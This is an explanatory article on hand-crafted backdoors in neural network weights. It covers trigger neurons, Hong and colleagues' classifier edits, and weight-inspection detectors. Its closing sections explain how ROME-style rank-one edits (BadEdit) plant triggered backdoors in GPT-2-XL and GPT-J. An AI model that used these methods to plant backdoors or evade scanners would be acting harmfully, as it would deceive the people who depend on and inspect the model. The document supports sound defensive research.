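# Hand-crafted backdoors in neural network weights, and whether inspecting the weights can find them

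## How a backdoor can be written into a network, and how weights can be inspected

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has built into a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The trigger can be a patch of pixels in the corner of a photograph, a phrase in a prompt, or something less visible. Without it, the network works normally and passes ordinary tests. Backdoors matter because most people who use a neural network did not train it. They download it from a public repository or pay a contractor for it, and they cannot see how the numbers in the file they receive were produced. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme called TrojAI, uses the word "trojan" for a backdoor.

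Attackers usually install backdoors by tampering with training data, but someone who has the file of a network's weights can also edit them directly. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) did this to image classifiers in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. An attacker who works this way chooses where in the network the backdoor goes. A defender with the same file can inspect the weights in the hope of finding a backdoor that testing misses, and in the simplest possible case this works.

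### Neurons, weights and biases

A neural network is a long calculation made of small units called neurons. A neuron takes several numbers as input, multiplies each by its own weight, adds up the products, and adds one more number, the bias. It then applies a fixed activation function to the total. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which Telgarsky (2015), in *Neural Networks Theory*, defines as max{0, r}: negative totals become zero, and positive totals pass through unchanged. So a ReLU neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ computes

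max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

An input with a positive weight raises the output, an input with a negative weight lowers it, and the bias b sets how large the weighted sum must be for the output to exceed zero.

Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A layer's weight matrix is a grid of its weights, with one row per neuron. A classifier's last layer outputs one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the classifier's answer. Training adjusts all the weights and biases in small steps over many examples, towards values that give correct answers. Because people don't choose the individual values, they can't readily tell what most of them do.

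A backdoor can be in a network's architecture or in its weights. In the lecture slides *Neural Networks*, Shalev-Shwartz separates the architecture (the graph of connections and the activation function) from the weights on that graph.

### Three ways to install a backdoor

Poisoning means training the network on tampered examples. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, credits the first backdoor of this sort to a 2017 attack called BadNets, whose inventors added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class of their choice. The classifier learned to link the patch with that class. Poisoning also works on text. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small language models to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. In a fraction of the examples, the question began with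 a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", and the model learned to agree with the user, right or wrong, when it saw such a phrase. Reese and colleagues cite successful attacks that poisoned only 0.005% of the training data.

Weight editing, the most literal way to hand-craft a backdoor, means changing chosen parameters in a finished network without further training. Hong and colleagues needed only a small set of samples resembling the training data. They used these to find which neurons they could safely alter, and ran them with and without the trigger to find which neurons responded most differently. NIST classifies direct changes to a trained model as "model poisoning", a slightly misleading label because the attacker may never touch a training example.

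The remaining route is to change the architecture by adding or rewiring operations, so that the backdoor no longer depends on the particular values of the weights. Reese and colleagues left such attacks out of their programme, arguing that a buyer can compare the network's definition with the published design and ask the seller to justify any differences. That argument is fair when a published design exists and someone makes the comparison.

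### A trigger neuron small enough to check by hand

Suppose a network's input is a string of n binary digits, the trigger S is one particular string, and |S| is the number of 1s in S. An attacker can build a single ReLU neuron with weight +1 at every position where S has a 1, weight −1 at every other position, and bias −(|S| − 1).

Suppose the trigger S is 10110. The weights are +1, −1, +1, +1, −1 and the bias is −2. On the input 10110, the weighted sum is 3 and the neuron outputs 3 − 2 = 1. On 10100, which is missing one of the trigger's 1s, the total is 2 − 2 = 0. On 10111, which has an extra 1, the total is 3 − 1 − 2 = 0. On 11111, the total is −1, which the ReLU turns into 0.

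For any S, the weighted sum on the exact trigger is |S|, and adding the bias brings it to 1. Each position where the input differs from S lowers the total by 1, whether the difference is a missing 1 or an extra 1. An input that differs from S in d places therefore gives 1 − d before the ReLU, and 0 after it whenever d is at least 1.

An attacker can turn this neuron into a backdoor by connecting its output to the score of a target class with a very large weight. The trigger then gives the target class the highest score. On every other input the neuron adds exactly zero, so the network's answers are the same as before the attack.

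Researchers describe a backdoor by two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor produces its intended output. Clean accuracy is the network's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The toy backdoor has an attack success rate of 100% and does not reduce clean accuracy. Trained backdoors come close. Khilar measured each number on 96 prompts and reports an attack success rate near 1.00 for a working backdoor, with clean accuracy unchanged at about 0.88.

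A tester could look for the toy trigger by trying random inputs. With n = 20 there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible inputs. A million random tests all miss the trigger with probability (1 − 1/1,048,576)^1,000,000, or about 0.39, so they find it about 61% of the time. With n = 64 there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ inputs, and a million tests find the trigger with a probability of roughly 5 in 10¹⁴. Trying every input would take almost 600 years at a billion tests a second. Trigger inversion, which runs the network and adjusts the input in whatever direction raises a suspicious output, does little better on this neuron because the neuron's output is flat at zero around nearly every starting point, which leaves no direction to follow.

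Someone with the weights can read the trigger from their signs, without searching. A positive weight marks a position where the trigger has a 1, and a negative weight marks a position where it has a 0. This is as easy at n = 64 as at n = 5.

Livni (2017), in *Deep Networks (take 1)*, uses neurons of this kind, with inputs of +1 and −1, to prove that a network with one hidden layer can compute every true-or-false function of n inputs. The proof uses one neuron for each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, while a backdoor needs only one such neuron. Hong and colleagues also build AND, OR and NOT from single ReLU neurons and insert this logic into trained classifiers. Bajcsy, Bros and Coudron (2024), in *Interactive Simulations of Backdoors in Neural Networks*, provide a web page where readers can plant cryptographic backdoors in small networks and defend against them.

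### Why trained networks are harder to read

The toy neuron detects the trigger by itself, with weights that serve no other purpose. In a trained network, an attacker can add the detector to weights that the network already uses for its normal task, so that no row contains only the trigger. Many trained neurons also respond to seemingly arbitrary patterns even when nobody has tampered with them. Reese and colleagues observe that an oversized network on a simple task has many parameters the task barely needs, and that these make a backdoor's effect on the weights hard to spot. A backdoor is harder to hide in a network that needs its full capacity for its task.

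The detector may also be spread across several layers. In one 32-layer language model, Khilar found that no block of four layers was necessary for the backdoor to work, although the first eight layers together were. Deep layers are also harder to interpret because their inputs are numbers computed by earlier layers rather than pixels or words, so a row of signs at layer 12 is not a pattern that anyone could type in.

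An inspector cannot expect to find a trigger neuron at any particular position in a hidden layer, because the neurons can be reordered, along with their biases and their incoming and outgoing weights, without changing the function the network computes. The next layer just adds up the same terms in a different order. A single layer of 100 neurons has about 10¹⁵⁸ such orderings. *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (2023) credits the observation of this symmetry to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. It also makes comparing the weights of two separately trained networks entry by entry meaningless. Some TrojAI detectors sorted the weights before analysing them, and others used statistics that don't depend on order.

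*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes how ReLU neurons can be rescaled, as well as reordered, without changing the network's function. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive number has no effect if its outgoing weights are divided by the same number. For example, the toy neuron works equally well with incoming weights of ±0.125 and an outgoing weight eight times as large. The raw size of a weight is therefore weak evidence on its own.

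### Structural, logical and spectral inspection

Structural inspection means examining the network's graph, the shapes of its layers, its connections, and any obvious regularities in its weights. For example, an inspector might compare the network's definition with the published design, or notice that one row of weights consists entirely of +1s and −1s while its neighbours look random. This takes little effort, and it works best against backdoors that their builders did not try to disguise.

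Logical inspection means turning the network into equations or true-or-false constraints and reasoning about them. For the toy neuron, the constraint is that the weighted sum plus the bias must exceed zero, with every input either 0 or 1. Exactly one combination of inputs, the trigger, satisfies it. A constraint solver, a program that searches for values meeting a set of conditions, would find the trigger immediately, without anyone having to notice the signs of the weights. Solvers can handle much more complicated systems, but their running time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

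Spectral inspection examines the weight matrix as a whole. A matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values are those stretch factors. A strong detector for one pattern tends to add a direction with an unusually large factor. For example, a layer of 64 neurons with 64 inputs and random weights of typical size 0.125 has a largest singular value of about 2. Replacing one row with the toy neuron's row of +1s and −1s, which has length √64 = 8, raises that value to at least 8. Reordering the neurons does not change the singular values, which is an advantage of the method, but rescaling the row can hide it. With weights of ±0.125, the row has length 1, like its neighbours, and the outlier disappears. A structural check could still find the row's suspiciously equal magnitudes.

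Inspectors often compute many such quantities at once. The TrojAI teams extracted minimums, maximums, means, norms and singular values from each layer, then trained a second, much simpler model on them to tell clean networks from backdoored ones. Cryptographers have proved, under assumptions about which computations are hard, that some backdoors escape every efficient inspection, including this kind.

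### What each kind of access gives

NIST sorts attackers by what they know, from black-box attackers, who can at most send queries and see the replies, to white-box attackers, who know everything about the system. The same scale fits defenders, except that a white-box defender, who has the full architecture and all the weights, usually doesn't have the training data.

A defender who can only query the network can measure its clean accuracy, but cannot measure an attack success rate without already knowing the trigger. Searching for the trigger with queries is limited by the same arithmetic as in the toy example. Access to the weights makes all three kinds of inspection possible. It also makes trigger inversion more practical, because the defender can calculate which change to the input raises a given output instead of guessing.

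A reference model, meaning a trusted version of the same network, helps inspection a great deal. Subtracting its weight matrix from the suspect's removes everything the two models share and leaves the weight difference, ΔW. If an attacker had overwritten one row of a matrix with the toy neuron, ΔW would be zero everywhere except in that row. Reese and colleagues found detection significantly easier when the suspects were all fine-tuned (trained further) from a single known model. They trained networks from scratch where they could, partly to prevent this kind of comparison, because a network trained from random starting weights has no reference model that can be usefully subtracted.

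Subtraction alone doesn't reveal the backdoor, because clean fine-tuning also changes weights. Khilar scored every token (a word or piece of a word) by how strongly ΔW acts on it, and found that the scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. The raw score mostly measured a property of the original model. The trigger stood out only after Khilar compared each token's score with its usual range across a handful of clean fine-tunes.

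A labelled collection of clean and backdoored models lets a defender learn what backdoors look like. TrojAI built 19,264 models for this purpose, about half of them with trojans. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a detector that learns from such data. A LoRA adapter is a small file of weight updates added to a large language model, so a defender can see what changed without subtracting the original weights. The detector used the geometry and spectrum of these updates to separate poisoned from benign adapters, and did so perfectly on held-out tests for three model families. The tests did not include an attacker who knew about the detector and tried to avoid it.

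Researchers can also use these collections to score detectors. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random backdoored model above a random clean one; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. TrojAI first used a score that heavily penalized confident mistakes, and switched to AUC after the competing teams had put much of their effort into adjusting their stated probabilities.

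### Four tasks that go by the name of detection

The easiest task is detecting that someone has altered a file. A checksum is a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, and in practice any change to a weight changes it. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, points out that a match shows only that the file is the one the checksum describes, so an attacker who supplies both can make them match. A mismatch doesn't prove that the file contains a backdoor, because every honest fine-tune also changes the checksum.

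Deciding whether a network has a backdoor means judging its behaviour, and ordinary faults can look like backdoors. A badly trained network may consistently mistake one class for another. A network without a backdoor may also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to cause an error. Reese and colleagues report that such false alarms were a problem throughout TrojAI, even though its organisers tried to reduce them by building accurate and robust models.

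Tanveer's own scanner also shows this difficulty. It marked four of the five backdoored files "backdoored", but marked the fifth and all 17 clean files "suspicious". Treating these verdicts as a ranking and counting ties as half gives an AUC of 0.90, even though the scanner cleared none of the clean files.

Locating a backdoor's mechanism means finding the weights or operations that carry it out, precisely enough that removing them would stop it. Recovering the trigger means identifying the input that activates the backdoor. In the toy neuron, finding one also finds the other, but in Khilar's language models the scan recovered part of the trigger without locating the mechanism. It returned one candidate from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, and in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors that candidate was a piece of the real trigger, such as "ledger" from "Quartz ledger:". When Khilar restored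 the original values of all the weights the scan had used, attack success stayed at 0.97, which showed that the scan had found a trace of the trigger in weights the backdoor did not need.

The result is impressive, but the models were small and the task was artificial. When Khilar simulated an attacker who trained the backdoor to suppress this statistic, recovery fell to 0 of 2 and the attack remained just as successful. Still, a recovered trigger has an advantage over any score, because anyone can test it by running the network on it.

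Conversely, a builder can put a digital-signature check into a network in a way that lets an inspector find the check but not work out any input that passes it. The inspector could then remove the check without learning a trigger.

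## Handcrafted backdoors in image classifiers

Hong and colleagues coined the term "handcrafted backdoor". Defences at the time mostly looked for traces of poisoning, which a backdoor edited into an already trained classifier may not leave. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) treats modifying parameters as a separate class of attack, alongside poisoning datasets and injecting backdoors while a model is running.

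The attacker could be a contractor who trains a model for a customer, an employee with access to the company's files, or a stranger who edits a public model and uploads it again.

### Logic gates made from single neurons

The method relies on the fact that a single ReLU neuron can act as a logic gate when its inputs are 0 or 1:

- NOT: the weight is −1 and the bias is 1. The output, max(0, 1 − x), is 1 when x is 0, and 0 when x is 1.
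- AND: both weights are 1 and the bias is −1. The output, max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), is 1 only when both inputs are 1.
- OR: both weights are 1 and the bias is 0. The output is 0 when both inputs are 0, and at least 1 otherwise.

(Hong and colleagues' formulas for AND and OR include a small margin ε, which has to be negative for the gates to work.)

With enough of these gates, an attacker can build any true-or-false condition on the inputs. For example, Hong and colleagues use two neurons to build the condition "x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1". One neuron computes NOT x₁. The other computes the AND of that result and x₂, so it outputs 1 on the input (0, 1) and 0 on the other three. A large weight from this second neuron to one class's logit (its score) completes the backdoor.

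A trained classifier is harder to edit by hand. Its neurons output many values besides 0 and 1, and many of those neurons already do something useful, so careless edits reduce accuracy. Further training by the owner tends to erase very small edits, and very large ones stand out among the other weights.

### A path from the trigger to the target class

Hong and colleagues start by looking for neurons that the classifier hardly uses. They set each neuron's output to zero in turn and measure the accuracy on a hundred or more images. If accuracy does not drop, they can edit that neuron safely. Most classifiers have plenty of spare capacity. In convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights called filters across the image, they could disable about 90% of the filters, one at a time, and lose less than 5% accuracy.

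A filter outputs a high number wherever the image resembles it, so an attacker can detect a trigger by giving a filter the trigger's pattern. For example, a 2 × 2 checkerboard filter with weights +1, −1, −1, +1 outputs 2 on a patch with the same pattern of bright pixels (1) and dark pixels (0). It outputs 0 on an evenly bright patch and −2 on the opposite checkerboard, and the ReLU turns the −2 into 0. Hong and colleagues typically replace one to three filters in the first layer. They then run clean and triggered images through the edited network and use the average difference between the results as the pattern for the next layer's filters.

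Fully connected layers follow the convolutional ones, and each of their neurons takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. The spare neurons' outputs on clean and triggered images overlap heavily at first in these layers. Hong and colleagues pick the 3–10% of neurons in each layer with the least overlap and adjust their incoming weights until the overlap is below 1%.

The next edit, the guard bias, protects the earlier edits from later training. Suppose an edited neuron outputs about 2, and rarely more than 3, on clean images and about 6 on triggered images. Lowering its bias by 3 brings the output to zero on nearly all clean images and leaves about 3 on triggered ones. Training changes a weight only if a small change to that weight would alter the error on the training examples. When the neuron's total is below zero, a small change to an incoming weight still leaves the output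 at zero, so further training on clean images does not move these weights.

Finally, Hong and colleagues increase the weights from these neurons to the target class's logit. The neurons output roughly zero on clean images, so these weights add almost nothing to the logit, but on triggered images the neurons push it above all the others. The attacker can choose a different target by changing only these weights.

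For some of the harder networks, the researchers also fitted the trigger to the network, adjusting its pixels to make the largest possible difference to the activations at an inner layer. They then edited only the layers after that one. The attack leaves the convolutional filters of such a network unchanged, so an inspector would find no copy of the trigger in them.

### How well the edited classifiers worked

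Hong and colleagues tested the method on MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 (small photos of ten kinds of object) and PubFigs (faces of public figures). They used a small fully connected network, plain convolutional networks, ResNet18 and Inception-ResNet. Each trigger was either a watermark or a pattern in the corner of the image (a plain square, a checkerboard or a block of random pixels). For comparison, they put the same backdoors into other copies of the classifiers by poisoning 5–20% of the training data.

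| Classifier and trigger | Accuracy before → after editing | Attack success | Attack success after fine-tuning | Poisoned version after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, fully connected, checkerboard | 97% → 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SVHN, fully connected, checkerboard | 81% → 81% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| SVHN, convolutional, checkerboard | 89% → 88% | 100% | 98% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, checkerboard | 92% → 91% | 97% | 88% | 82% |
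| PubFigs, Inception-ResNet, watermark | 98% → 99% | 99% | 98% | 94% |

Attack success was at least 96% in every reported combination, and accuracy fell by at most about three points. The results leave out combinations where the trigger did not suit the network or where both editing and poisoning failed, so the 96% minimum applies only to the attacks that worked.

The edits needed 50 to 250 images. On CIFAR-10, 50 were enough for 100% success, while poisoning needed at least 1,000 to do about as well. The comparison slightly favors editing, because the editor starts from a trained classifier and uses the images only to measure its neurons. Editing took a few minutes on a laptop for the smaller networks and about an hour for the face classifier.

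Fine-tuning for five passes over clean images left attack success at 88% or more. The hand-edited backdoors survived this better than the poisoned ones, except for a watermark backdoor on CIFAR-10, which kept 92% success against 96% for its poisoned counterpart. Hong and colleagues accept that fine-tuning always removes a backdoor if it runs long enough, because it then amounts to training a new model.

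Fine-pruning, which removes filters that respond weakly to clean images and then fine-tunes the rest, left the attack success rate between 81% and 96% and lowered accuracy by 5%. The hand-edited backdoors did better than poisoned ones on SVHN, by 9 to 27 points, but worse on CIFAR-10, by 5 to 17 points. Adding random noise to all the weights until accuracy fell by 5% left the success rate at 98% or more, and clipping the largest weights left it at 86% or more.

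Hand editing can also avoid some side effects of poisoning. A poisoned network often responds to patterns that its attacker never chose, and a defender can search for these. Hong and colleagues ran such a search on fully connected networks. The patterns recovered from poisoned models worked as triggers on 44–97% of images, compared with 13–19% for hand-edited models. The gap nearly vanished in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The hand-edited models were also more robust to adversarial examples, in one case classifying 62% of them correctly, compared with 15% for the poisoned model.

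Hong and colleagues report that an attacker who knows about a defence, such as fine-pruning or the trigger-inversion tool Neural Cleanse, can adjust the weight edits to make that defence less effective.

### What their check of the weights could have caught

In an appendix, Hong and colleagues examined the weights by comparing the distribution of values in each layer with a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, which trained weights usually follow. They plotted the results for clean, poisoned and hand-edited versions of the fully connected SVHN classifier, the model in which they had edited the largest share of weights. All three versions followed the bell curve closely, and the researchers concluded that a defender would have difficulty identifying the edited model this way, even with a clean one for comparison. Their evidence for this is limited to the plots, as they give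 no test statistic, threshold or detection rate.

A check like this can catch a weight far larger than the others in its layer, or edits extensive enough to change the layer's overall spread. Hong and colleagues kept every edited weight within its layer's existing range and edited only a few neurons, so the matching curves are unsurprising.

The check also doesn't take into account where each weight is. If someone shuffled all the weights in a layer at random, the classifier would stop working but the distribution would be exactly the same. A filter in the shape of the trigger therefore looks the same in the plots as the same numbers in a random order. In the convolutional SVHN classifier, for example, the first layer has 32 filters, each with a 5 × 5 grid of weights for each of three colours, which makes 2,400 weights. A hand-made filter replaces one grid of 25 weights, about 1% of the layer,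 which would be barely visible in the distribution. Someone who displayed the layer as 96 small pictures might spot a checkerboard, although trained filters also have patterns.

If the attacker started from a public model, subtracting the original weights would be a much stronger test, because the difference, ΔW, would show exactly which weights had changed. A contractor's customer can't run this test because they have no original model to compare against.

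The guard bias may also be detectable, because it produces neurons that are inactive on ordinary images but have large weights to a single class. A defender with some clean images could list such neurons, though some would probably exist in clean networks too. The fine-pruning test did not cover these neurons, because it removed only convolutional filters and the guarded neurons are in the fully connected layers.

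### Small changes to many weights

Garg, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, had earlier put backdoors into finished networks by changing the weights only slightly. They trained a network on a mixture of clean and triggered examples. If a training step left a weight more than a fixed distance from its original value, they moved it back within that distance. With a limit of 0.005 per weight, a 56-layer network for CIFAR-10 reached an attack success rate of 99.9%, and its accuracy fell from 93.3% to 92.0%. With a limit of 0.002, the attack success rate was 75%.

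Garg and colleagues' attack is closer to poisoning than to handcrafting, because the new values come from training on triggered examples. Hong and colleagues made substantial changes to a few neurons, which ΔW would pinpoint, while Garg and colleagues made tiny changes throughout the network. Garg and colleagues point out that an owner might mistake these for rounding errors from storing the weights at lower precision. The disadvantage for the attacker, according to Hong and colleagues, is that random noise can erase changes this small.

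### Data-free backdoors and the scanners that catch them

In 2024, Cao and colleagues removed the need for sample images altogether in *Data Free Backdoor Attacks*. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) explains that the attacker starts by picking a first-layer neuron and designing the trigger to suit its weights, with each pixel as bright as possible where the weight is positive and as dark as possible where it is negative. This reverses the construction of the toy trigger neuron, but anyone who knows which neuron to inspect can again read the trigger from the signs of its weights. The attacker also edits all the later layers to carry the signal to the target class.

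Some scanners are faster than the attack, which takes about 11 milliseconds. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents DFBScanner, which reads only the weights and biases of the last layer. It computes up to 62 quantities for each class, such as the average weight, the length of the class's row of weights, and the bias, then compares the result with the average for clean networks. In the test, DFBScanner flagged all 64 data-free backdoors and none of the 64 clean networks, taking about a quarter of a millisecond per network.

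An older scanner that uses only the average weight found all 32 backdoors in ResNet18 networks, but only one of the 32 in VGG16, another common architecture. DFBScanner avoids this failure partly by using a collection of clean and backdoored models with known architectures to choose its quantities and threshold. A defender would have to build that collection first.

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, also caught all 64 with no false alarms. Their tool, HTell, feeds random numbers into the final part of the network and checks whether one class responds too strongly. It needs no images, but it runs part of the network, so it is not purely an inspection of weights.

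Both tools focus on the end of the network, and both miss most backdoors that leave that part unchanged. DFBScanner detected 11.7% of trained backdoors of this kind on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on a traffic-sign dataset. HTell detected 10.7% on CIFAR-10, but 92.1% after its developers moved the probe one block earlier in the network, where the backdoors had left a trace.

Neither study included Hong and colleagues' classifiers, and nobody appears to have published a test of a weights-only detector on them. A last-layer scanner might well find these backdoors, because the attack's last step increases the weights to one class in the layer that DFBScanner reads. But the edited weights stay within the layer's normal range, so a scanner calibrated on other attacks might miss them.

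### HAMLOCK: half of the backdoor in the chip

Amgain and colleagues designed an attack, HAMLOCK, that keeps part of the backdoor out of the model file. They edit at most three neurons to output unusually high values when the trigger is present. The chip that runs the network contains the rest of the backdoor, so nothing in the network itself connects those high values to a wrong answer. One small extra circuit in the chip reads a few bits of the neurons' outputs, and another adds a large amount to the target class's score. The attacker therefore has to control the design or manufacture of a custom chip, and the attack does not cover ordinary processors.

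On unaltered hardware, the edited networks gave the target answer for at most 0.6% of triggered images. On the altered chip, the one-neuron version gave it for every triggered image and the three-neuron version for 93–100% of them. Accuracy fell by less than three percentage points, and the extra circuits added at most 0.1% to the chip's area.

Neural Cleanse and MNTD, a detector trained on a collection of models, flagged none of the HAMLOCK files. This is weak evidence that the edits are hard to find, because both tools also missed every data-free backdoor that Amgain and colleagues gave them. Two other tools, which look for triggered images while the network is running, provide a more informative comparison. They recognised data-free triggers with AUCs of at least 0.89, but were no better than guessing on HAMLOCK's networks without the chip.

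Strictly speaking, a HAMLOCK file contains no backdoor, since the model in it classifies triggered images correctly. An inspector could find only the neurons that detect the trigger. Amgain and colleagues concede that a defender who examines individual first-layer neurons might notice the one-neuron version, so they spread the edits over several layers in the other version. A scanner like DFBScanner would find no evidence of the one-neuron version, because the last layer is unchanged. Swarup Bhunia, one of HAMLOCK's designers, says in Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* that an effective defence would check the finished chip for malicious circuits and monitor the model for anomalies as it runs.

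### The argument that no general detector can exist

Hong and colleagues believe that no defence can stop every possible backdoor, although for any particular backdoored network there is some defence that would detect it. Both claims can be true because a program that tests for one known trigger will catch the network that responds to it, but won't help detect a network with a different trigger.

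Hong and colleagues compare finding a backdoor in a neural network to finding one in ordinary software. Suppose a company pays a contractor to write a program and receives only the compiled binary, which a computer can run but people can't easily read. Scanners can recognise known malicious code, and other tools can remove code that never runs, but no automated tool can reliably find a new backdoor. Neural networks can also compute arbitrary functions, and an attacker can set millions or billions of weights to any values. By contrast, someone making an adversarial example might be limited to changing 1,024 pixels by 3% each. Hong and colleagues add that verifying a neural network is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

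However, NP-hardness is about the worst case. It implies that no known fast method works on every network, but one might still work on the networks that attackers build. Finding an input that switches on a chosen neuron is NP-hard in general, yet a constraint solver finds the toy neuron's trigger immediately. To show that a backdoor is hidden, one would need reason to think that networks like it are hard to analyse and that an attacker can produce them while knowing the trigger. Cryptography offers problems with both properties, but Hong and colleagues' edits do not use them.

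They also mention that recurrent networks, which feed their outputs back in as inputs, can in theory carry out any computation, so there are some questions about them that no algorithm can answer. This does not apply to the classifiers they edited. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255, so there are 256³⁰⁷², or about 10⁷³⁹⁸, possible images. Nobody could ever check them all in practice, but an algorithm could in principle.

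The software analogy is fair, but virus scanners are useful even though none is perfect, and DFBScanner's 64 out of 64 is a similar sort of success. The more serious difficulty is that attackers can adapt to the scanners in use, though only to those they know about or can anticipate. They also cannot change a file that other people have already downloaded, so defenders can scan it again with every new tool.

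Finding backdoors is in one respect harder than the verification problem in the NP-hardness result, because verification means checking a property specified in advance. A person looking for a backdoor usually knows neither the trigger nor the target class, and may have no definition of the correct answer for every possible image.

### Proof that training went as agreed

Hong and colleagues suggest that the customer require evidence of how the contractor produced the network, rather than search it for backdoors. This evidence could be a zk-SNARK, a short cryptographic proof that someone carried out a computation correctly, which others can check without repeating the computation. The contractor would prove that the delivered weights are the output of the agreed training program on the agreed data. If anyone edited the weights afterwards, they would no longer match the proof.

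This was not practical at the time. Training is partly random even at the hardware level, because fast floating-point arithmetic does not give exactly the same result every time. It was also not feasible to check such a long computation efficiently. A related scheme, proof-of-learning, checks whether a model was produced by training, but it has the same problem with randomness.

They also doubted the value of designing networks so that people can understand the purpose of every connection. A connection that serves a useful purpose can also serve a malicious one, and if people could understand a model line by line, they could write an ordinary program instead.

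A proof of training would rule out hand editing but not poisoning. If the agreed training data contained poisoned examples, an honest contractor would produce a backdoored network with a valid proof. In the main case Hong and colleagues consider, the customer supplies the data and can at least inspect it. Someone who downloads a finished model from a public repository has no agreement with its makers, so a proof would help only if the makers also published the data and the training program.

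## Small edits to a language model's weight matrices

Hong and colleagues rebuilt a few neurons at a time, but people who edit language models by hand usually make a slight change to one large matrix, using a formula from research on how these models store facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the formula as part of a method called ROME (rank-one model editing), which replaces single facts, such as the city where the Space Needle stands, without retraining the model. An attacker can use the same formula to install a backdoor.

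### How a language model looks up a fact

In each layer of a language model, attention moves information between tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. The MLP is a small network with two weight matrices. The first matrix, followed by an activation function, produces a long list of neuron outputs. The second turns that list into a vector, which the model adds to the token's internal representation.

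Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts through GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored the original internal values in one place at a time. Restoring the output of a middle-layer MLP at the last token of the name recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention at that token recovered only 1.6.

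They inferred that the MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts, and they treated the second matrix of each MLP, W, as a store of keys and values. The key k is the list of neuron outputs for a subject such as "Space Needle". Multiplying it by W gives the value, v = Wk, which later layers use to produce "Seattle". Changing the fact requires changing W so that k gives a different value while other keys give nearly the same values as before.

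### The rank-one update

ROME's formula for the edited matrix Ŵ is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

- W is the original matrix.
- k\* is the key to change. Meng and colleagues averaged it over 50 short random texts placed before the subject's name.
- v\* is the new value. They found it by optimisation, searching for the vector that makes the model most likely to give the new answer without changing its general description of the subject.
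- C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys that the matrix ordinarily receives. They estimated it from Wikipedia text. It measures how heavily ordinary keys use each direction.
- Λ is a column vector, proportional to the difference between the new value and the old one. The symbol ᵀ turns a column into a row.

Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*, because the denominator of Λ cancels. For any other key k, the output changes by (v\* − Wk\*) times the ratio k\*ᵀC⁻¹k / k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*. This ratio is small unless k resembles k\*.

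For example, suppose W has rows (3, 2) and (1, 5), and C is the identity matrix. The key (1, 0) returns the value (3, 1), and the key (0, 1) returns (2, 5). To make (1, 0) return (4, 0) instead, the editor adds a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The edited matrix has rows (4, 2) and (0, 5), and the key (0, 1) still returns (2, 5).

Both rows of the added matrix are multiples of (1, 0). A matrix whose rows are all multiples of one row has rank one, and ROME's update always has this form. In a test on 10,000 facts, GPT-2-XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time after the edit.

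### BadEdit: a trigger as the key

A ROME edit changes the output only when a particular key comes up. If that key belongs to a trigger and the value leads to an output the attacker chose, the edit is a backdoor. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) built backdoors this way in GPT-2-XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, both small, old models by 2026 standards.

A trigger can appear in any sentence, and its key varies with the words around it, so one key is not enough. Li and colleagues wrote or collected 15 example sentences, inserted the meaningless word "tq" at a random place in each, and took a separate key and value from each one. They also edited in the correct answers for the same 15 sentences without "tq" to protect the model's normal behaviour. They spread the changes over three neighbouring layers and applied them in small batches.

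The table gives the attack success rate before and after further training on clean data, which was the task's own data for the first two rows and general instructions for the others.

| Task | Output chosen by the attacker | GPT-2-XL | GPT-J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment of film reviews | "Negative" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 89% |
| Topic of news stories | "Sports" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 85% |
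| A person's mother tongue | "Hungarian" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Opinion on a topic | A negative opinion | 96% → 83% | 97% → 84% |

The edited model's clean accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the original's. Poisoning GPT-2-XL with the same 15 examples gave only 74% success on film reviews and cut the model's score on an unrelated question-answering test by a quarter. Poisoning with the full set of 67,349 examples matched the edit's success but took more than two hours, compared with two minutes for the edit.

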